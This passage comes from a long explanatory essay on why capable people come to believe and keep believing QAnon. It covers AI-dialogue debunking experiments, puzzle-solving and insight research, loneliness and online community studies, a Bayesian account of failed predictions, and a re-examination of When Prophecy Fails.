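| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 5.7% |
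| **Second study** | | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Single message | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Unrelated conversation | 1.4 | 1.5% |

In the first study, the standard dialogue reduced average belief from 80.5 to 69.6. Only the version without facts did clearly worse. In that version, the AI still told people it thought their theory was false, but it relied on stories, metaphors and appeals to feeling. It compared one theory to a game of telephone, in which a story changes as people pass it on. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. A typical claim in those versions was that a horizontal rod along the top held out the flag on the Moon.

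This comparison helps answer the objection that participants were only being polite. Participants in the version without facts could also tell that the AI was meant to persuade them, yet they hardly changed their ratings. If participants had been trying to please the experimenters, warning them that the AI would try to persuade them should also have made the effect larger, but if anything it was slightly smaller.

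After subtracting the small change in the control group, the single message had an estimated 79 per cent of the full dialogue's effect, with a wide plausible range of 58 to 101 per cent. Still, most of the effect doesn't seem to depend on the AI listening patiently or wearing people down.

The experiments can't rule out that warmth or conversation makes some difference. In the first study, Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences at least about half the size of the standard effect. The instruction not to use facts also removed logical arguments and cited sources, so the experiments can't show which of these mattered most.

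### Theories closer to the truth

Another reason to think people were responding to evidence is that their beliefs changed least on some of the partly true theories. The AI had instructions to argue against every theory, including these. Across the versions that used evidence, average belief in a faked Moon landing fell by about 21 points and belief that 11 September was an inside job fell by about 18. But belief in theories about MKUltra, a real CIA programme of mind-control experiments, did not fall. If people had simply been deferring to a fluent AI, their belief in the MKUltra theories would have fallen too.

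The MKUltra group had only 17 people, so that result alone proves little, but a broader comparison points the same way. The researchers used another AI model to label the theories, and it labelled about 70 per cent of those in the first study false or mostly false. When they kept only these, the average drop in belief after the standard dialogue grew from 11.0 to 13.4 points, while the drop after the dialogue without facts shrank from 3.8 to 2.9.

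### Important beliefs and beliefs that friends share

If motives protect a belief, they should protect it most when it matters to the person's view of the world. In the second study, people who called their theory very or extremely important moved 9.8 points more than the control group, compared with 14.7 points more for everyone else. This gap could easily be due to chance. But Costello and colleagues found a clearer gap of the same kind in one of the 2024 experiments, and importance also weakened the effect of the single message. Importance probably makes a belief harder to shift, though far from immovable.

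The results for friends and family are similar. The researchers asked participants whether people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the dialogue reduced belief by 7.3 points more than the control conversation did, compared with about 13 points in the whole sample. The researchers also tested for a steady trend across all participants, but could not rule out chance. For the single message the trend was clearer, and the effect in the top quarter was only about 4 points. Even these beliefs moved, as the researchers emphasise, but they seem to have moved less.

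The number of counterarguments people said they had heard before made no noticeable difference to how much they changed their minds. This is a little surprising, because someone who has already heard the case against a theory should have less to learn. It suggests that most of the earlier counterarguments were poor, like the insults the teenage Scott Alexander received when he asked sceptics about Atlantis. People who rated the earlier counterarguments as weak did change their minds less than others. They may habitually dismiss criticism, or the arguments against their theories may really be weak.

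Education is the closest proxy for ability in these data. More educated people responded slightly less to the full dialogue and slightly more to the single message, but both differences could have been due to chance. There is no consistent sign that educated believers used their skills to resist the evidence.

### How much of the motivated account survives

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that evidence can't change conspiracy believers' minds, or that they only pretend to care about it. Someone who professed a theory only to please their friends would have no reason to change their answer after learning that a flag had a rod in it.

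But most participants still believed their theory afterwards. Even in the more successful second study, 77 per cent of those who started above the midpoint were still at or above it at the end. The size of the change also varied widely between people. Of 1,058 participants in the first study who received evidence and explained their reaction, 474 had not lowered their rating at all. The others' ratings must have fallen by about 20 points on average to produce the overall result. Some of those 474 thought the AI had agreed with them.

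In the second study, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, which takes the odds from about 4 to 1 down to about 2 to 1. On average, then, people treated the AI's evidence as only about twice as probable if their theory was false as if it was true. The proper likelihood ratio is far larger for the Moon landing, which left behind rocks, photographs and thousands of witnesses.

Participants may have moved too little because they wanted to keep their beliefs, but partial trust in the chatbot could also explain the size of the change. Anna's half-trusted report reduced the odds by a factor of 7/3, which would take someone from 80.5 to about 64, close to the change seen in participants. Even a participant with no preference either way might reasonably have given an unfamiliar chatbot only partial trust. Costello and colleagues did find that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more,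 by about 17 points compared with 11 for the less trusting. The data do not show how much of the remaining belief was due to doubts about the source and how much to wanting to keep the belief.

Kunda's version of motivated reasoning is also compatible with the results. If people keep a welcome belief only while they can justify it, then rebutting their particular justification should make them less confident. The experiments count against a stronger version, in which desire alone sustains the belief and the reasons people give have no effect on it.

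Selective search is harder to assess because participants in the experiments had to read the counterevidence to finish the survey. Outside the laboratory, they could have closed the page or never opened it. A person who weighs evidence fairly can still reach badly mistaken conclusions if she reads only one side.

### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

Believers who respond to good arguments might also respond to bad ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were initially unsure about. The AI could raise their belief about as much as it could lower it.

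The truth had an advantage only when the speaker had to be accurate or someone else could reply. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and a later conversation that corrected the false claims undid their effect.

This result suggests a less flattering reading of the debunking experiments. The AI's evidence was mostly good, but participants usually could not check it during the conversation, so they were responding to how good it looked. A new QAnon follower also received many specific claims, with dates and screenshots, from people who seemed to have done their research. Those claims could persuade an able and fairly open-minded person for much the same reasons, even without a strong wish to believe.

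Such a follower would still have had to stay on the message boards and ignore criticism that was easy to find. What people want to believe may affect these choices more than it affects how they judge any single argument.

### From paid volunteers to followers of Q

Costello and colleagues sorted the theories in *Just the Facts* by topic, but no group was specific to QAnon. The closest groups were 38 people who believed in an elite paedophile ring and 60 who believed that a secret elite controls the world. Belief in a secret elite fell by about 16 points among those who received evidence. Believing in a paedophile ring commits a person to much less than believing QAnon does, since the ring need not involve Satan or military tribunals.

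Experiments on related beliefs give some indication of how QAnon believers might respond to counterevidence. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, which many QAnon followers also accept. AI dialogues reduced their confidence more than a plain statement that the claims were false, and confidence fell most among the strongest believers. Because that group started out more confident, they did not necessarily end up less convinced than the others.

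In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues had similar success with theories closely tied to religious and ethnic prejudice, some of which QAnon repeats. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extends the method to new events, which matter for QAnon because its followers absorb each one into the story. The paper's first experiment began in July 2024, about three days after a gunman shot at Trump in Pennsylvania, when theories about the shooting were still forming.

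All of these studies used volunteers. Those in *Just the Facts* were paid to take online surveys, and 56 per cent had a bachelor's degree, compared with 36 per cent of American adults aged 25 and over. They signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few dropped out when they found out, so they had not come looking for a debate. But someone who lists a theory when a survey asks for one is in a different position from Gilbert, who was publicly known as a believer. Giving up the theory would have meant admitting that years of her work were worthless.

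The experiments also changed one belief at a time. A QAnon follower who loses a favourite proof still has hundreds of others and may barely notice. Jadeja gave up the whole theory after losing his favourite proof, but he had already begun to doubt it.

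## Belonging, status and the pleasure of solving puzzles

Someone in Valerie Gilbert's position who gave up QAnon might lose friends, a reputation among other followers and a hobby she enjoyed. Followers can get company, status and a feeling of discovery from QAnon whether or not the cabal exists, so any of these could keep a person interested in a false theory.

The company QAnon offers could attract people who have moved to a new town or fallen out with their family, however well they reason. If so, future believers should be lonelier than other people, or should get to know believers before becoming believers themselves. The status it offers could attract someone who is good at research or programming and feels that nobody notices. In that case, the keenest followers should be those who get the most praise, and they should lose interest when the praise stops. People can also enjoy the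 feeling of discovery without an audience. If that feeling matters, they should find a connection more convincing when they spot it themselves than when they read about it in someone else's post.

### The comparison with alternate reality games

In an alternate reality game, players follow a story through real websites, phone numbers and places, and solve puzzles together. One of the first was *The Beast*, which Microsoft developed in 2001 to promote a Steven Spielberg film. Adrian Hon, lead designer of the later game *Perplex City*, writes in an essay for Vice that a film website suggested searching for the name Jeanine Salla. The search led to more than twenty fictional websites, which received 25 million hits by the end of the day.

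The New Atlantis' *Reality Is Just a Game Now* describes a game that promoted the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. Fans found dollar bills on which George Washington looked like the Joker. The words on the bills led them to a website and then to a meeting place, where a plane wrote a phone number in the sky. At one point players gave a name at a bakery and received a cake with a phone inside.

Players share what they find online. The first person to solve a puzzle can win what Hon calls "local fame", and people with obscure knowledge get a rare chance to use it. In 2020 Hon pointed out that QAnon works in much the same way, with Q supplying the clues, followers interpreting them together, and good interpretations earning praise. He thinks the internet makes both QAnon and these games possible, but he doesn't claim that Q copied the games.

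The games have answers, however. In *QAnon resembles the games I design*, Berkowitz (2021) recalls sending players into a basement to find an easy clue. Three scraps of wood on the floor happened to form an arrow pointing at a blank wall. The players decided that the clue was behind the wall and that the tools lying around were meant for reaching it. They were picking up crowbars when the organisers stepped in.

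The players had experienced apophenia, which means seeing a meaningful pattern in unrelated things. Game designers have to steer such players back to the real clue, but QAnon has no real clue because nobody designed a solution. Intelligence may therefore help less than people expect, because the ingenuity that tends to help players solve a puzzle sooner just produces more wrong answers when the puzzle has no answer.

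Even a false alarm can look like a success. Berkowitz describes how followers decided that a tweet by James Comey, a former FBI director, contained a hidden warning of an attack on a school fundraiser in California. They alerted the school and the FBI. The organisers cancelled the event because they feared that believers would turn up to guard it. No attack took place, which is what the followers would have expected if they had prevented one.

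Some people are still decoding the Q drops. In *ATTEMPTING Q DECODE THROUGH THE PATTERN LENS*, PetroniusMaximus (2026) shared an analysis on Free Republic that appears to come from a chatbot. It counts 4,953 drops and adds up the digits of that number to get 21, which is a Fibonacci number (in the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, each number from 3 onwards is the sum of the two before it). About one in eight four-digit numbers would pass this test. The analysis also divides 4,953 by 1.618 and presents the result, about 3,061, as interesting because it is close to 3,000. Anyone who tries enough tests this lenient will find a match, and the same is true of matching drops to the news.

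Game players had ways to control their speculation. The Cloudmakers, a group that formed around *The Beast*, labelled guesses "SPEC" so that nobody would mistake them for facts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a few members suggested using the group's skills to find out who was responsible, and other members quickly stopped them. The Cloudmakers enjoyed solving puzzles as much as QAnon's followers do, so enjoyment alone doesn't explain why people come to believe something like QAnon.

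The New Atlantis also warns that game designers may tend to see games everywhere. The comparison to games helps explain why decoding is fun, but it isn't evidence that the fun made anyone believe QAnon.

### Why amateurs might prefer QAnon to research

In *Epistemic Minor Leagues*, Scott Alexander takes up Hon's idea and asks why people would look for discoveries in QAnon. He thinks people have a "discovery drive", a desire to find things out and contribute them to a community that cares. People have an equivalent desire in sport, which mediocre athletes can satisfy by playing against one another in minor leagues. Research has no minor league, because somebody has already discovered gravity, and an amateur can't discover it again by competing only against other amateurs.

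Professional research may not satisfy the drive either. Alexander imagines a biology student who spends ten years on fungal ribosomes, only for someone else to make the one interesting discovery left, which few people care about. He contrasts the student with a QAnon devotee who makes five earth-shattering discoveries in two hours. That experience could appeal to a capable person with a good job. Jason Gelinas had one at Citigroup, but working on banking software was unlikely to offer him anything comparable.

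Alexander says that Hon satisfied the same drive for discovery by connecting QAnon with games, and that he is satisfying it himself by writing about Hon. He thinks amateurs can make real contributions, perhaps because there are so many questions, or because somebody has to dig up old answers. He once won a research prize for a paper that mainly applied another psychiatrist's theory of panic disorder to a puzzling patient. If he is right, this drive leads people to true conclusions as well as false ones, and it matters a lot whether anyone can show them when they are wrong.

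Most followers don't seem to gain much status, at least by starting discussions. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (2020) found that a handful of users made over 72.8 per cent of the submissions to a QAnon forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. *The Gospel According to Q* (2021) found that followers often read and discuss the drops but don't help spread them. Other followers could still earn praise for a clever comment, or enjoy watching the mystery unfold, as readers of detective stories do. One man told a journalist how "deeply pleasurable" it was to write his QAnon "stories" after his children were asleep.

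Gelinas is mixed evidence for the status explanation. His site QMap drew millions of visitors, but he hid his identity, so it could not have impressed his colleagues or neighbours. He may have enjoyed being important to strangers, or he may have cared more about the cause than the recognition. Gilbert fits the explanation better because she posted openly and was proud of her skill with symbols. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to check whether followers became more active after receiving praise.

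A conspiracy theory can have an elaborate plot and still attract few followers. Rothschild's *How Trump’s ‘Grand Conspiracy’ Investigation Failed to Become the New QAnon* (October 2026) describes the Trump administration's theory that senior officials schemed together for years to bring Trump down. The theory has a huge cast and intricate secrets, but it has not excited many voters. Rothschild thinks they care more about inflation, the war in Iran and the Epstein affair. The theory may also have less appeal because government prosecutors are doing the investigating, which leaves less for amateurs to do, but we can't tell from a single case which explanation is right.

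### Why a sudden solution feels true

People sometimes solve a problem suddenly and feel pleasure and certainty as they do. Psychologists call this insight, or an "aha moment". The feeling deserves some trust, because solutions that come with it are more likely to be right. But it can also make an unrelated claim seem true.

For *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (2022), Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues wrote 15 claims that are hard to prove or disprove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". They scrambled the last word of each claim, turning "illusion" into "oinliusl", and gave participants 15 seconds to solve the anagram. Participants then saw the full claim, rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and said whether they had had an aha moment.

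Unscrambling "illusion" provides no evidence about whether free will is an illusion. Yet the average rating was 7.21 when people reported an aha moment and 6.35 when they did not. In a repeat with new participants, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. Solving the anagram could not fully explain the difference, because among correctly solved anagrams in the first sample, the ratings were still 7.28 with an aha moment and 6.29 without one.

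The researchers could not control who had an aha moment, and people reported theirs after rating the claim, so someone who liked a claim might have been more willing to report one. A second experiment dealt with part of this problem by randomly varying when people solved the anagram. One group solved it as part of the unfinished claim, as before. Another solved it separately, waited ten seconds and then saw the claim. Aha moments were about equally common in both groups, but the average rating was 6.94 in the first group and 5.98 in the second. People who rated all the claims before they saw any anagrams gave an average of 5.90.

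The feeling therefore seems to make a claim more persuasive only when the two occur together. Filling in the missing word may also do so for other reasons, such as the extra attention it requires. The effect was less than one point on a 12-point scale, and the researchers did not test whether it lasted.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest QAnon as a possible real-world example. A Q decoder's insights are about the theory itself, and she may have hundreds of them, so the effect could be larger than in the experiment. Nobody has measured this. A direct test would be to let some people find a match between a drop and a news story, show the same match to others, and compare how convincing each group finds it.

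Researchers can also induce false insights in people. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, people saw words on a theme and then tried to solve anagrams, some of which looked like a word on that theme but had a different solution. These misleading anagrams produced most of the false aha moments. Q did something similar by telling followers that the cabal reveals itself through symbols such as owls and horned skulls. As Berkowitz points out, rock stars make the sign of the horns all the time, so anyone who looked for these symbols was sure to find some.

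False insights felt weaker than true ones, on average, so people may be able to learn to tell them apart if they practice on problems where they find out the answer. A programmer who suddenly sees the cause of a bug can run the program and check. After years of this he might reasonably trust the feeling of insight, and he could keep trusting it when he reads Q drops, where he has no such check. This could be one way skill misleads people, though it is only a conjecture.

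### Whether believers are lonely

If people turn to QAnon for company, we might expect believers to have few friends. In March 2022, PRRI asked Americans to name up to seven people they had discussed important matters with in the previous six months.

| | Believers | Doubters | Rejecters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of people named | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Named nobody | 12% | 9% | 7% |
| All or most of their contacts regularly talk to each other | 64% | 56% | 52% |
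| Talk about politics with none of their contacts | 22% | 11% | 6% |

Believers have almost as many close contacts as other people. The small difference seems to come entirely from people who named no contacts. If the averages include them, believers who named at least one listed about 4.7 contacts (4.1 divided by 0.88), compared with 4.6 for doubters and 4.7 for rejecters. Some of the people who named no contacts may have been trying to finish the survey quickly.

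QAnon believers' contacts are more likely than other people's to know one another. A close-knit group could reinforce a shared belief, but more than a fifth of believers talk about politics with none of the contacts they named. These believers must discuss QAnon with other people, perhaps online, or not discuss it at all.

Loneliness is the painful feeling of having fewer or worse relationships than one wants, so a person with several close contacts can still be lonely. *Loneliness trajectories over three decades are associated with conspiracist worldviews in midlife* (Bierwiaczonek, Fluit and colleagues, 2024) reports on 2,215 Norwegians followed from 1992, when they were about 15 on average, until 2020. Those who were lonelier as teenagers, or grew lonelier over the years, were slightly more inclined to see conspiracies in their forties (standardised effects of 0.11 and 0.17). The researchers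 measured conspiracy belief only at the end, so some participants may have been suspicious as teenagers and lost friends because of it.

Bertlich, Bräscher and colleagues (2025), in *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, measured loneliness and conspiracy belief several times during the pandemic, in two studies of 1,604 and 1,502 people. Lonelier people again believed more in conspiracy theories. But a rise above a person's usual level of loneliness did not predict a later rise above their usual level of conspiracy belief, or vice versa. The first study lasted only about seven months, and people prone to conspiracy beliefs were more likely to drop out, so a small or slow effect could have gone undetected.

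Loneliness may make some people slightly more receptive to conspiracy theories, but it doesn't explain most belief in QAnon. Nothing in PRRI's figures suggests that the typical believer lacked company.

### What belief costs at home

People who believe in QAnon can lose friends and relatives over it. Doan, Russo and De Francisci Morales (2026), in *Beyond the Rabbit Hole*, analysed 12,747 posts from r/QAnonCasualties, a Reddit forum for people who feel they have lost someone to QAnon or similar theories. They used software to find recurring themes in how the posts described the believer's earlier life, what triggered the change and what followed. Relatives and friends wrote about arguments, aggression, broken contact and lost careers. The trigger they mentioned most often was the Covid-19 lockdowns (2,402 posts), while 1,714 posts gave no clear trigger.

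Some posts described a believer who had always seemed highly intelligent. This theme appeared mainly in stories that began with a health crisis or drug use. Those events may explain the change better than any appeal QAnon has for clever people.

The writers' feelings depended slightly on how they understood the change. They were more likely to express anger and disgust if they traced it to the believer's politics or religion, and more likely to express fear and sadness if it involved a decline in health than if it began on social media. The software sometimes mistook the feelings of someone the writer quoted for the writer's own, so small differences in emotion may be unreliable.

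These posts give only one side. A believer might describe the same quarrel as years of ridicule from a family who refused to look at the evidence. People also tend to visit a support forum because something has gone wrong. A couple who agreed never to mention Q at dinner would have no reason to post, so the study can't show how often belief damages a relationship.

Other research suggests that nonbelievers also distance themselves from believers. Bertlich and colleagues cite a study of conspiracy theories about the 2010 plane crash that killed many members of Poland's government. It found that people who rejected the theories wanted more distance from believers than believers wanted from them. *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities* (2024) describes how forum members encourage one another, and how a related group holds weekly sessions to practise talking to believers.

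### Whether the community or the belief comes first

The best evidence that contact with believers draws people in comes from Reddit. Phadke, Samory and Mitra (2020), in *What Makes People Join Conspiracy Communities?*, identified about 30,000 users who started posting in one of 56 conspiracy forums. They matched these users with others who never did, based on when they joined Reddit, how much they posted and what kinds of forum they used. They compared the two groups' activity over the six months before the first group started posting in conspiracy forums.

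Future joiners differed most from other users in how much of their conversation was with people who already belonged to conspiracy forums. When this share was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a user was a future joiner were almost five times as high (e^1.58 = 4.9). Future joiners also had more of their posts voted down or removed elsewhere on Reddit. A statistical model using only individual characteristics, such as the emotions in a user's writing, could identify future joiners 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Adding the social information raised this to 73 per cent.

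Contact may not be the reason all of these users joined. They were already writing posts like those in conspiracy forums before they joined. Someone who becomes interested in secret plots will probably talk to others with the same interest, annoy other users and eventually find a forum on the subject, even if nobody recruits them. Phadke and colleagues also counted a single post as joining, and some people may have posted only to argue.

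Still, contact plausibly matters, since people have to hear about a theory before they can believe it. A capable person, even one with plenty of friends, could meet a QAnon follower in an online discussion, find one of the puzzles intriguing and start reading.

Companionship may matter more later. Once relatives stop calling, other followers may be the only people who still want to talk, and a believer who changes her mind risks losing them too. In an interview study that Bertlich and colleagues cite, 15 former believers said they had felt isolated both when they took up conspiracy theories and when they left the community. Their accounts suggest why someone might stay, but the study did not include people who stayed.

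Researchers could test whether the company of other believers sustains belief by following the members of a group after it suddenly closes. Reddit created this opportunity when it banned two large QAnon forums. *The Gospel According to Q* found that links to collections of Q drops kept appearing elsewhere on the site, mostly in right-wing forums, but we can't tell from those links how many former members still believed.

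## How the theory survives failed predictions

Friends and enjoyable puzzles gave people reasons to keep following Q, but followers also had to make sense of Q's public errors. The first drop falsely announced that Hillary Clinton was about to be arrested. A few hours later, Q claimed, also falsely, that the authorities were detaining her but had not arrested her yet.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "The last bus leaves at eleven" is falsifiable because anyone can wait at the stop and check. Q's claim about Clinton was also falsifiable, and it turned out to be false. The claim that a cabal secretly influences world events is much harder to contradict because it makes no specific prediction. Followers could therefore drop QAnon's specific claims as they failed and keep the vague one.

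### Deciding which assumption to blame

A theory makes predictions only with the help of auxiliary hypotheses, the side assumptions that connect it to what people observe. For example, someone waiting for the eleven o'clock bus also assumes that her watch is right and that the timetable is current. If no bus comes, at least one of her assumptions is wrong, but she can't tell which from the missing bus alone.

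The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment tests a theory together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is wrong. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended this point to all beliefs about the world. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) illustrates it with the orbit of Uranus. After the planet was discovered in 1781, astronomers noticed that its orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory of gravity. They could have rejected the theory, but their prediction also assumed that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated that an unseen planet would explain the irregularities, and a year later astronomers observed that planet, Neptune.

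Le Verrier then tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also didn't match predictions. He proposed a planet called Vulcan, several astronomers reported seeing it, and he died convinced that it existed. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

Inventing an auxiliary hypothesis after a failed prediction is therefore not a mistake in itself. Le Verrier did it both times, and each time he proposed a planet that astronomers could look for, although they found only one of the two.

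The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell when such repairs have gone bad. He described a theory as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, the theory's defenders revise the belt and keep the core. In a healthy series of repairs, each new version predicts something that the old one did not, and some of these new predictions come true. In a degenerating series, the repairs only explain failures after the fact, or their new predictions keep failing too. Lakatos set no limit on the number of bad repairs before people must give up a theory, because a struggling theory can recover.

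### How much a failure should cost

Bayes' rule shows how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in each of the beliefs behind it. Suppose a follower is 90% confident that the plan is real, meaning that Trump is about to have the cabal arrested, and thinks that if it is real, there is a 20% chance that Q's dates are literal. Suppose also that the arrests must happen on the day Q named if both are true, and never happen on that day otherwise.

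The day passes without arrests. This was certain if the plan is not real, and had a probability of 0.8 if it is, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8. Her odds fall from 9 to 1 to 7.2 to 1, and her credence falls from 0.9 to about 0.88. Gershman uses a general formula for this, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

P(h given d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a given h)) / (1 − P(a given h) × P(h))

Here h is the central claim, a is the auxiliary hypothesis and d is the failed prediction.

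The failed prediction counts almost entirely against the idea that the dates are literal, which she never believed very strongly. If she had instead been 0.9 sure that they were literal, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.1, and her credence in the plan would have fallen to about 0.47. How far her credence should fall therefore depends on how sure she was beforehand that the date was literal, which is easy to misremember. Someone who told her family on Monday that the arrests were certain to come on Friday can't fairly say on Saturday that she never took the date literally.

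Ten failures can lower a believer's credence a lot or hardly at all, depending on the excuses. Suppose each date has its own independent excuse, so that learning that one date was not literal gives her no information about the next. Then every failure multiplies her odds by 0.8. After ten failures, her odds are 9 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.97 to 1, and her credence is about 0.49.

Now suppose one excuse covers every date, such as that Q never gives real dates. The first failure still lowers her confidence to 0.88, but later ones don't lower it further because she no longer expects anything to happen on the dates. The theory then predicts nothing about those dates, so she has no reason to stay up for the next one.

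When a prediction fails, a follower can reasonably blame the weaker assumption first and lose only a little confidence in the theory. But it is unreasonable for her to use the general excuse whenever a date fails and then treat the next date as literal, because she gets the excitement of a prediction without ever risking her belief. It is also a mistake to invent a new excuse for each failure and ignore the small loss of confidence each one should cause, since these losses add up.

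The calculation also assumes the 0.9 without justifying it. A high credence withstands failed predictions equally well whether or not the person had good reasons for it, and many followers relied on Q's apparent successes, which were almost worthless as evidence.

This may be why Jitarth Jadeja stayed through all the failed dates of early 2018 but left after losing his favourite proof. A failed date might reasonably have lowered the odds he gave Q of being genuine by a fifth. But if he had thought the "tip top" phrase was 500 times as likely from a genuine Q as from a fake one, learning that it proved nothing should have divided those odds by 500.

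Gershman stresses that a person can resist counterevidence in this way without motivated reasoning. He doesn't claim that people are this rational, and he notes that nobody had systematically tested whether they are. But people do invent auxiliary hypotheses. Participants in one experiment did so in 27 per cent of cases when given conflicting information, although they could have resolved each conflict by deciding that one source was unreliable. Similarly, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

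### The record of failed predictions

Q and Q's followers made many predictions that anyone could check. These are some of them:

| Date | Predicted event | Who predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2017 | Arrest of John Podesta | Q |
| 10 February 2018 | Mass suicide of people Trump was targeting | Q |
| About 16 February 2018 | Car bombing in London | Q |
| March 2018 | Appearance of a "smoking gun" video of Clinton | Q |
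| 20 January 2021 | Mass arrests at Joe Biden's inauguration | Followers |
| 4 March 2021 | Trump's inauguration as the 19th president | Followers |
| 13 August 2021 | Trump's return to office | Followers |
| 2 November 2021 | Appearance of John F. Kennedy or his son in Dallas | Followers |

None of these events happened. Q also made vaguer predictions that are harder to judge, such as that Pope Francis would have a "terrible May" in 2018.

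Q explained the early failures by saying that "disinformation is necessary". A real insider might want to mislead the cabal, which could read the posts, just as the Allies misled Germany about where they would land before the Normandy landings in 1944. But if any drop might be false and followers can't tell which, even a genuine insider's drops are useless to them as information. Followers who accepted the excuse should have stopped decoding the drops, but many carried on.

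By January 2021 Q had stopped posting, and followers were choosing the dates themselves. When a prediction failed, they could now also say that they had misread the plan. When Biden took office without any arrests, some moved the date to 4 March. They borrowed their reasoning from "sovereign citizens", a movement that regards most American laws as illegitimate. On this account, the United States became a corporation in 1871, so Ulysses Grant, the 18th president, was the last legitimate one. Trump would become the 19th on 4 March, the day presidents used to take office.

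The March prediction rested on at least three shaky assumptions: that the corporation existed, that it made every later president illegitimate, and that somebody was about to restore the old system. But like the hypothesized planet Vulcan, it could be tested, because it specified what to look for and when. When the day passed, followers moved the date to 20 March and then to 13 August.

QAnon's followers kept making falsifiable predictions that turned out to be false, so it is slightly wrong to call the theory unfalsifiable. It fails Lakatos's test because many of the repairs to it produced new predictions, and none of the major ones came true.

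The longest-lasting excuse was that Trump could not order arrests while he was out of office. This was reasonable in itself, but it implied that the arrests would come if he returned to office. He returned in January 2025, and nearly two years later the promised reckoning has not happened.

Even a follower who ignores Q's dates should lose confidence as years pass without the promised arrests. Trump has been president for about five of the years since Q's first post. Suppose she thinks that, if the plan were real, the arrests would have an even chance of starting in any year he was in office. Five years without them multiply her odds that the plan is real by 0.5⁵, or 1/32. If she started at 9 to 1, her odds fall to about 0.28 to 1, a credence of 0.22. She can avoid this only by saying that the plan might take decades, which is not what Q told people to expect.

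### Who left after January 2021

On the day of Biden's inauguration, Ron Watkins, the suspected author of most of the drops, told followers to go back to their lives. Some said online that they felt duped, while others looked for a new date for the predicted events.

It is hard to find out how many people left QAnon. After the attack on the Capitol, Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts that shared QAnon material, so a fall in posts could mean that people had stopped believing or had lost their accounts.

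Agreement in PRRI's polls that a storm was coming rose in the year after March 2021, so the polls don't show a collapse in belief. But these are totals, which could have risen even if committed followers had left, as long as a larger number of other people began to agree. The storm statement also gives no date, so someone could still agree with it after all of Q's predictions had failed.

The calculation above suggests that the followers who took the inauguration date most literally were the most likely to leave, but this is a guess. There is better evidence that followers disagreed about which repairs to the theory to accept. Hundreds of people gathered in Dallas in November 2021 to see a dead Kennedy return and announce Trump's reinstatement. By one estimate, only about a fifth of QAnon followers believed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was still alive, and most of the others thought the idea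 was farcical.

### What happened when the flying saucers didn't come

The usual reference on failed prophecies is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers had secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area. Martin said aliens had told her of a great flood on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

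No saucers came, and early that morning Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now phoned the newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. He thought members who had given up jobs and possessions could not bear to have been wrong, and each new convert would help reassure them.

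In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew this. The group had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed, so its interest in converts can't have been a response to the failure. Martin's most important follower, the doctor Charles Laughead, had written to more than fifty editors and publishers, and Martin had clashed with the police over her work with high-school students.

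The researchers had also interfered with the events they were studying. The group regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead told him about everything he had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up only after this, and then wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer had faked messages from aliens for one of the members.

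Kelly also found that the belief did not last. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. The group broke up. Martin worked as a medium for many more years, and she doesn't defend the prophecy in any of the 24 volumes of her teachings that her later followers compiled.

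Other researchers have had trouble finding the pattern Festinger described. Kelly cites a study of Pentecostals who did not start seeking converts after their predicted apocalypse did not come, and one of a Baha'i group that shrank and lost conviction. Jehovah's Witnesses won fewer converts after failed predictions. Kelly's *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023) disputes the common view that religious groups usually survive such failures. Researchers can easily find groups that still exist, but may never hear of those that fell apart within a week. Of five groups that one influential review cited as survivors, two had disintegrated immediately and a third had lost many members.

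Defenders of cognitive dissonance theory have two good replies. The historian Aaron Gulyas says in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, responding to an article in the *New Yorker*, argue that one flawed study does not disprove a theory that many experiments support. *cognitive dissonance and journalism* also quotes them as saying that Festinger never claimed failure always strengthens belief, or strengthens it permanently.

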